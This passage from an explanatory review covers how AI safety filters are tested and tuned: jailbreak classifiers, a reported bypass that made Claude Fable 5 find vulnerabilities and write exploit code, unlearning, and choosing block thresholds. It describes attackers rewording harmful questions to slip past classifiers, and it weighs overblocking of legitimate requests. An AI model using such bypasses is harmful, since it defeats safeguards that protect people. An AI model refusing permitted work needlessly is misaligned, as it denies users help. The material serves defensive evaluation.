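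They tested a version for chemical weapons on 5,681 attacks that used techniques left out of this process. The protected model refused more than 95% of them, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The remaining rate, which is the share of attacks the protected model didn't refuse divided by the share the unprotected model didn't refuse, was therefore below 0.06 (5 ÷ 86). This is close to Peng and colleagues' result for unseen variants, although the two sets of attacks are different. Here too, the researchers assembled the test attacks themselves.

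Sharma and colleagues had also invited outside testers to attack an earlier prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours on it, and none of their reports contained sufficiently detailed answers to all ten test questions. One of the two main methods in the most successful reports was to reword a harmful question until it looked harmless. Sharma and colleagues argue that this method mostly exploited the automatic grading and that many of the answers were much less useful than their scores suggested. The prototype also blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for practical use.

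The later chemical weapons version blocked far fewer ordinary conversations, but its results show how much the choice of harmless prompts matters:

| Harmless prompts | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations with Claude | 0.38% more than without classifiers |
| Chemistry questions in MMLU | 1.50% |
| WildChat conversations about chemistry | 3.4% more than without classifiers |
| Graduate-level chemistry questions in GPQA | 26.05% |

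Sharma and colleagues attribute the high rate on the hardest questions mainly to the classifiers' limited understanding of chemistry. When they compared equally robust classifiers, the larger ones generally had fewer false positives.

They also found that adding examples of permitted topics to the training data improved the detection of attacks by more than 40%. A classifier that can better distinguish attacks from harmless prompts can use a stricter threshold without blocking more of the harmless ones.

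### Later tests of the same approach

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe two further classes of attack that got past the first system. They therefore redesigned it so that a classifier judges each answer together with its prompt. A simple classifier reads the protected model's activations in every conversation and passes suspicious conversations to a larger classifier.

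Testers found one serious way around the final version in about 198,000 attempts. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older design. At that rate, they would have found about four in 198,000 attempts, so finding one is only modest evidence that the new design is more robust.

The new system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in December 2025. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the earlier figure of 0.38%, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. Most of the drop must therefore come from something other than the new design, such as different training data or thresholds.

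They calibrated their classifiers on WildChat but give no refusal rate for close harmless neighbours. They mention that the activation-based classifier flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A low refusal rate on ordinary traffic could hide these false positives, as it did for chemistry.

### One repair in public use

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that in June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to make the model Claude Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. In response to their report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

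This is similar to Peng and colleagues' result for the same kind of attack. Anthropic gives no figure for unseen variants and doesn't report how many more harmless requests the classifier flags.

The additional flags are overblocking by Anthropic's own definition. It has published lists of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block, and debugging is on the harmless list. But it sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, to reduce the chance of missing a dangerous one. It calls this a "safety margin", and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

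Anthropic made a similar choice for biology. It expected to block many legitimate questions and send them to a less capable model, but accepted this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. A developer can reasonably block many legitimate questions when a missed attack could do that much harm.

### Forgetting everything except permitted subjects

In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) argue that models can't generalise well enough from a list of harmful examples. They instead list only what the model should keep, such as medical knowledge for a medical chatbot, and make it forget everything else. The method is meant for specialised products.

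The training loss has two parts:

loss = λ × average log probability of text that the model generates + (1 − λ) × ordinary training loss on the permitted subject

The first part of the loss is lowest when every possible next word is equally likely. Suppose a model knows only four words and gives one a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. The average log probability, weighted by these probabilities, is about −0.17. If all four have a probability of 25%, it is −1.39, the lowest possible value. Training therefore turns the model's answers on other subjects into gibberish, while the second part of the loss preserves its answers on the permitted subject. When the software detects nearly equal probabilities, it replaces the gibberish with a fixed refusal.

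For comparison, Sasaki and colleagues used gradient ascent to unlearn 40,000 listed harmful examples, along with the same medical training. This reduced attack success on plain harmful questions to zero for all four models they tested. They then combined the questions with 20 jailbreak prompts that were not in the training data. The table shows attack success on the larger of the two resulting sets, which has 4,340 prompts.

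| Model | Original | Medical training only | Listed harms unlearned | Exclusive Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.1% | 52.6% | 22.9% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.2% | 58.9% | 23.3% | 0.2% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 11.1% | 52.6% | 22.9% | 0.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 26.6% | 45.6% | 41.9% | 0.2% |

Medical training alone made three of the models much easier to jailbreak, so the medically trained models are a fairer baseline than the originals. After unlearning the listed harms, the jailbreak rate was 0.40 to 0.44 times that baseline for the three smaller models and 0.92 times for the largest. SKU, a more elaborate method that also starts from listed harms, reduced attack success to between 5.7% and 10.9%.

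These results don't contradict those of Peng and colleagues. Sasaki and colleagues used 40,000 examples of harmful questions and answers, not jailbreaks, whereas the *Rapid Response* classifier was trained on an example from each family of jailbreaks and thousands of imitations. Their results show that a list of harmful content may not cover new jailbreaks that disguise it. They don't test whether adding examples of those jailbreaks would help, or compare their method with an input classifier.

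How well unlearning listed examples blocks jailbreaks also depends on which subject the model is allowed to keep. When Sasaki and colleagues kept mathematics instead of medicine, unlearning the listed harms reduced jailbreak success to 0.6% or less for both one-billion-parameter models. For the three-billion-parameter Llama, jailbreaks still succeeded 9% to 11% of the time, compared with 0.3% or less with Exclusive Unlearning.

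Exclusive Unlearning also relies on a sample, though a much broader one. In the main experiments, the model generated 40,000 imaginary conversations to forget, with user prompts of 64 tokens (words or word fragments). When the researchers shortened these prompts to 16 tokens, jailbreak success on the smallest Llama model rose from almost zero to between 33% and 40%.

### What Exclusive Unlearning costs

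The medical models kept most of their medical ability. The largest model's average accuracy on four sets of medical questions fell from 50.6% to 47.5%, while two of the smaller models improved slightly. Losses outside medicine were severe. The largest model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 71.3% to 0.4%, and its MMLU score fell from 44.2% to 23.1%, which is close to random guessing. These losses would be very bad for a general assistant, but a hospital might accept them in a medical chatbot.

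The forgetting was also easy to reverse. Further training on only 400 ordinary instructions raised attack success to about 40%. Sasaki and colleagues conclude that the harmful abilities were suppressed rather than erased, and recommend the method only for models that nobody will train further.

Forgetting everything outside the permitted subject still leaves the problem of close neighbours, because a dangerous question can fall within that subject. A request for help with poisoning someone may resemble an ordinary question about a drug overdose. Sasaki and colleagues found that the model often still answered general questions about health and biology after unlearning, because it represented them much like medical ones. The harmful questions they examined were far from medicine in the model's representations, and the jailbreak prompts were general-purpose rather than designed for a medical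 chatbot. The near-zero attack success rates are therefore weak evidence of how the model handles harmful requests that look medical.

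## How to choose and measure the radius

A developer releasing a product should decide how far a redaction should reach before building it, because that determines which neighbours to test and which errors matter most. Most of these researchers instead built the redaction first and then measured its reach.

Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot that answers readers' questions about a new detective novel, in which the gardener murders Lord Ashby. The chatbot must not reveal who the murderer is, so the publisher has a classifier first give each question a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, the software replies "No spoilers, please" and the chatbot never receives the question.

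### Write down the scope

Before collecting any test questions, the publisher sorts some examples into three lists.

| Block | Answer | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| "Who killed Lord Ashby?" | "Who was Lord Ashby?" | "Should I trust the gardener?" |
| "Was it the gardener?" | "What does the gardener grow?" | "Does the gardener appear in the sequel?" |
| "Was it the cook?" | "Who killed Julius Caesar?" | "How many people does the detective arrest?" |

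"Was it the cook?" belongs in the first list even though the cook is innocent. If the chatbot answered "no" about the cook but refused to discuss the gardener, the refusal would reveal the murderer.

To find the disputed cases, two people can sort the same questions separately and compare their lists. The publisher can then rule on each disagreement, or leave the disputed questions out of both coverage and preservation and report separately how often the software blocks them. The publisher has to decide before the test, because afterwards it is tempting to declare every missed question out of scope.

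### Decide who will supply the inputs

If the chatbot has only ordinary readers, the publisher needs to know how often their usual questions reveal the murderer. A persistent reader keeps rewording the question until one version works. To guard against such readers, the publisher should score each fact by the wording most likely to reveal it, as in the tests of unlearned facts, or limit the number of attempts.

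If the publisher releases the chatbot's weights, the redaction has to be in the weights themselves, and the tests have to include vectors and further training. A publisher has little reason to do all this, since a determined reader can read the last chapter. The rest of this example assumes a hosted chatbot and ordinary readers.

### Build the neighbours by kind

The publisher needs a separate set of questions for each kind of neighbour: misspellings, paraphrases, translations, yes-or-no questions and indirect questions such as "Who goes to prison at the end?" Mitchell and colleagues suggest translating a question into another language and back to get a paraphrase. They find hard out-of-scope examples by searching a large collection for questions whose embeddings are close to the edited question's. Here, this might find "Who found Lord Ashby's body?" *PatchBench*'s neighbour sets are also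 a useful guide, because they separate harmless prompts that share the target's words from those that share its form.

At least one in-scope and one out-of-scope kind of question should be kept out of the classifier's training data and used in the test. Otherwise the test shows only how well the classifier handles kinds it has already seen. Peng and colleagues found a gap between seen and unseen variants of jailbreaks.

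Someone then has to read the questions, because automatic rewording often changes the meaning. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) studied classifiers that recognise medical questions and questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. They had a language model reword a message in which the user says they like chatting to humans and asks "are you one?" One result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the user is talking to a robot.

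Two people checked 290 of the altered sentences. Depending on the person and the topic, they judged that 70% to 88% of the language model's rewordings stayed in the same class as the original. For misspellings and word changes made by simple rules, the range was 85% to 98%. The two often disagreed about which sentences had changed class, so unclear cases need a discussion as well as a second reader.

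Such errors distort the measured coverage. If a fifth of the publisher's supposed paraphrases no longer ask about the murderer, a perfect classifier will let them through, and its measured coverage will be only 0.80. Comparing embeddings can remove some bad rewordings, but someone still needs to read them. One such filter kept 91% to 93% of the medical rewordings, and Casadio and colleagues note that their human readers gave much lower estimates of similarity than the filter did.

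Finally, the publisher should run the chatbot on the whole set without the classifier, to get a baseline for the remaining rate. The same run shows which harmless questions the chatbot answers badly even without the classifier. The publisher should keep a list of the questions that never revealed the murderer, since a later, better language model might interpret them correctly and reveal it.

### Measure several thresholds

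With a threshold, coverage and preservation are curves, and a single pair of numbers gives only one point on each. The publisher can record the scores once and then calculate both fractions for every possible threshold. Here are three points from an invented test:

| Threshold | Coverage, direct questions | Coverage, indirect questions | Preservation, same characters | Preservation, other questions |
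|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.999 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the classifier catches 90% of direct questions but fewer than half of the indirect ones. If most in-scope questions were direct, the average catch rate across all of them would obscure this gap.

Fuchi and Takagi combine their four scores for an erased image generator into one by multiplying them and taking the fourth root. This penalises a single bad result more than an ordinary average does. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.52, while their average is 0.70. The combined score is useful for ranking methods, but someone repairing the redaction still needs to know which of the four was low.

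### Set the threshold from the costs

Let L be the cost of a leak, B the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless question, and p the probability that a question is in scope. Letting the question through has an expected cost of p × L, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. Blocking is cheaper when:

p × L > (1 − p) × B

p > B ÷ (L + B)

If a leak is 20 times as bad as a wrong block, L = 20 and B = 1, so the publisher should block any question with more than a 1 ÷ 21 ≈ 4.8% chance of being in scope. Most of the questions just above that threshold will be harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule behind this threshold, which is to choose the decision with the lowest expected loss.

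The language-model editor SERAC applies a stored edit when its scope classifier gives a probability of at least 0.5. By the cost rule, this cutoff is right only if missing an in-scope question is as bad as changing the answer to an out-of-scope one. The editors with learned distance thresholds don't explicitly account for how bad each error is either, so a developer who uses one still has to check which error the threshold favours.

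### Allow for the base rate

The rule needs the probability that a question is in scope among the questions readers really ask. A classifier's score may not be that probability. If the publisher trained the classifier on equal numbers of in-scope and out-of-scope questions, a score s has to be corrected for the real proportions:

odds that the question is in scope = [s ÷ (1 − s)] × [share in scope ÷ share out of scope]

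Suppose only 1% of readers' questions are in scope. The cutoff of 1 ÷ 21 corresponds to odds of 1 to 20, so s ÷ (1 − s) must exceed (1 ÷ 20) × 99 = 4.95, which means a score above 0.83. If 10% of the questions were in scope, a score above 0.31 would be enough. The acceptable risk is 4.8% in both cases, but the same score implies a lower probability of being in scope when in-scope questions are rarer. If the scores already reflect the real proportions, the publisher should use 4.8% as the cutoff, because correcting for the base rate again would count it twice.

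Results for a real classifier show how much this matters. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) trained a small classifier based on the language model BERT to detect harmful text, and tested it on 100 toxic and 100 harmless prompts. The counts below follow from the published precision and recall, and the costs again use L = 20 and B = 1.

| Threshold | Toxic prompts missed | Harmless prompts blocked | Cost in this test | Cost per 10,000 prompts if 1% are toxic |
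|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 14 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 286 | 874 |
| 0.13 | 0 of 100 | 59 of 100 | 59 | 5,841 |

The lower threshold performs far better than the higher one when half of the prompts are toxic, and far worse when 1% are. Its results here are also better than they would be on new prompts, because Kezins and colleagues set it just low enough to catch every toxic prompt in this test.

### Check the threshold against measured costs

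Lecture slides from SLDS LMU, a machine-learning group at the University of Munich, warn that the theoretical threshold isn't always best, for example because the model is the wrong type or has too little data. They recommend testing many thresholds on data the model didn't train on and picking the one with the lowest total cost. In their example of a bank deciding whether to lend, the best measured threshold for one model was far from the theoretical one.

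The same can happen with the detective novel. Say that 10,000 questions include 80 direct and 20 indirect questions about the murderer, 900 harmless questions about the same characters and 9,000 other questions. The fractions in the publisher's test then give these costs:

| Threshold | Leaks | Wrong blocks | Cost if L = 20 | Cost if L = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.8 | 810 | 866 | 1,370 |
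| 0.30 | 7.4 | 225 | 373 | 1,705 |
| 0.80 | 19.0 | 36 | 416 | 3,836 |

With L = 20, a threshold of 0.30 gives the lowest loss of the three, although the formula gave 0.83. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.30 blocks about 201 more questions, of which about 12 (5.8%) are in scope. That is slightly more than the 4.8% at which blocking becomes worthwhile. Under the formula, these questions would fall below 4.8%, so the classifier's scores are too low for them.

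### Who sets the costs

No test can determine L and B, because they depend on whose losses count. The publisher hears about leaks from angry readers. Readers who get a pointless refusal may stop using the chatbot without complaining, so a publisher that counts only complaints will set B too low. One solution is to have different people propose L and B, then publish their ratio along with the results.

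Casadio and colleagues argue that a safety filter should block whenever there is doubt, since a refused harmless question is merely inconvenient. That is reasonable for a single question about painkillers, but wrong blocks aren't spread evenly over users. With L = 200, the threshold in the table with the lowest total loss is 0.05, which blocks 40% of harmless questions about the novel's characters and only 5% of other harmless questions. A reading group that wants to discuss the gardener would find the chatbot nearly useless. The publisher can allow for this by setting a higher B for harmless questions about the characters.

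### What a clean test proves

The publisher may find no leaks at all in the test. If the true leak rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean test 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent trials without a leak | Highest plausible leak rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
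| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 trials, 3 ÷ n is a good approximation of the limit. A single leak in 300 trials raises the limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

These limits apply to the mixture of questions in the test. If 300 clean trials cover ten kinds of question, with 30 of each, the leak rate for translations alone could still be as high as 9.5%. A publisher that wants to show a rate below 1% for every kind needs about 300 questions of each. Asking the same question 300 times doesn't help, because it measures the leak rate for only one wording.

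### Why one generator's paraphrases are not independent

The formula also assumes that the results are independent, which is rarely true when one language model writes all the paraphrases. The model may reuse a few sentence patterns, and a classifier that catches one example of a pattern will probably catch the rest.

Statisticians often correct for this with an effective number of trials. If the questions fall into groups of m, and ρ measures how closely the results within a group agree, from 0 for no connection to 1 for identical results:

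effective number = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Suppose a test uses 300 paraphrases that follow 15 patterns, with 20 questions for each. If ρ = 0.2, they count as about 62 independent trials, and a clean test is consistent with a leak rate as high as 4.7%. If ρ = 1, they count as only 15, and the leak rate could be as high as 18%. The publisher can't estimate ρ from a clean test, because all the results are the same, but can raise the threshold until some questions get through and then check whether those questions share a pattern.

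*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.857 between answers from the same model and 0.750 between answers from different models. Using several models should therefore add more variety than asking one model repeatedly, though the paper examined open-ended writing rather than paraphrases.

Different models may still repeat each other. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, which formed two main clusters, one around a river and the other around a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues dispute this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). They found one dominant image and many rarer ones, and argue that answers to the same prompt will naturally resemble each other more than answers to unrelated prompts. They also found that changing the instructions reliably made the answers more varied.

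The publisher can act on both findings by using several models and prompting each for questions that vary in style, length and kind of speaker. It should also use one model's questions only for testing, and add questions from real readers, who will ask things nobody thought to request from a model.

### Guarantees for a number of changed words

Some researchers prove that a classifier's decision can't change within a certain distance of an input, instead of testing a sample. This is called certified robustness. For text, the distance is often the number of words added, deleted or replaced.

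Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, get such a guarantee by deleting words at random. Their software makes thousands of copies of a text, deletes most of the words from each, classifies what is left and takes a majority vote. Suppose it deletes each word with a probability of 90%, and someone replaces one word of the original. In 90% of the copies that word is missing anyway, so the replacement can change the vote by at most 10 percentage points. With r replaced words, the largest possible change is 1 − 0.9ʳ. If 95% of the copies originally voted to block the text, the lowest possible share afterwards is:

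five replaced words: 0.95 − (1 − 0.9⁵) ≈ 0.54

six replaced words: 0.95 − (1 − 0.9⁶) ≈ 0.48

The majority is therefore safe against any five replacements but perhaps not against six. Similar calculations cover added and deleted words. The software estimates the vote from a sample, so it uses a cautious lower limit in place of the 95%, calculated on the same principle as the limits for a clean test.

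Huang and colleagues improve the method by deleting a larger share of the words from longer texts, which can usually lose more and stay recognisable. The table gives results for a deletion rate of about 90% at average length. Misclassified texts count as having a radius of zero.

| Task | Average length in words | Accuracy without deletion | Accuracy with deletion | Average certified radius in words |
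|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings of Yelp reviews | 134 | 69.3% | 57.0% | 1.0 |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 88.0% | 2.9 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 97.9% | 5.7 |
| Spam emails | 228 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 6.3 |

Tuning the deletion rate separately for texts of different lengths raised the average radius for spam to 12.4 words. Huang and colleagues also plot the share of texts that are correctly classified and certified at each radius, because an average doesn't show how many texts have no guarantee.

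*CluCERT* (2025) describes a related method that replaces random words with similar ones before the vote. The method is designed for changes to a few words in a text.

### Why that distance is not meaning

A guarantee against a few changed words works well for misspellings but covers few paraphrases. For example, "Who killed Lord Ashby?" can be rephrased as "Which character turns out to be the murderer?", which shares no words with it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that counting changed words is only a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

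For short questions, a guarantee that the classifier treats nearby texts alike can make it block harmless neighbours. "Who buried Lord Ashby?" is one word away from "Who killed Lord Ashby?", so a classifier that blocks the second question with a certified radius of one word must also block the first.

Measuring distance between embeddings leads to a different problem. Casadio and colleagues drew a small cube around the embedding of each question about medicine or robots. They tried to prove that the classifier gave every point in the cube the same label. To see how useful the cubes were, they counted how many altered versions of the questions fell inside them.

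| Distance from the centre of the cube to each face | Cubes proved, robot / medical | Altered sentences inside, robot / medical |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 88.67% / 97.86% | 1.95% / 0.09% |
| 0.05 | 0.00% / 5.00% | 38.47% / 28.49% |

The proofs worked for the small cubes, but those cubes contained almost no other sentences. Nearly all the points in them are vectors that correspond to no text, so a proof about them gives little assurance about the questions people type.

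Casadio and colleagues got better results by fitting a region around each sentence and its rewordings and training the classifier on those regions. In the best medical test, they verified 73.5% of the regions, and the verified regions contained 70.6% of the altered sentences. The two figures are probably so close because the researchers used the same altered sentences to build and test the regions, so the second figure may not hold for new paraphrases.

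A proof can be correct and still cover the wrong sentences. A few regions built from questions about robots also contained versions of unrelated questions, including "Are you a chump?" The classifier would always treat that as a question about robots. This affected at most three of 3,400 regions, and it didn't happen with the medical questions.

Kezins and colleagues looked for guarantees in the last layer of three classifiers. They drew boxes around the activations of 10,000 toxic prompts and calculated the lowest score in each box. This takes one calculation per box, because the lowest score is always at a corner. Every arrangement of boxes they tried contained a point the classifier would let through.

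Such a point might not correspond to any real prompt, but some of the original toxic prompts also scored far below the threshold. The largest classifier, based on Llama, caught all 100 toxic prompts in its ordinary test, which by the formula for clean tests is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 3%.

Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell curves to the activations and estimated what share of toxic prompts each classifier would catch. The estimates were 90% for the GPT-2 classifier, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. In the ordinary test, however, the Llama classifier was right on 98.5% of the prompts and the GPT-2 classifier on only 80%. The researchers had to fit Llama with a simpler curve that ignores correlations between activations, so the estimates depend partly on how well the curve fits. They also cover only the kinds of toxic text found among the 10,000 prompts.
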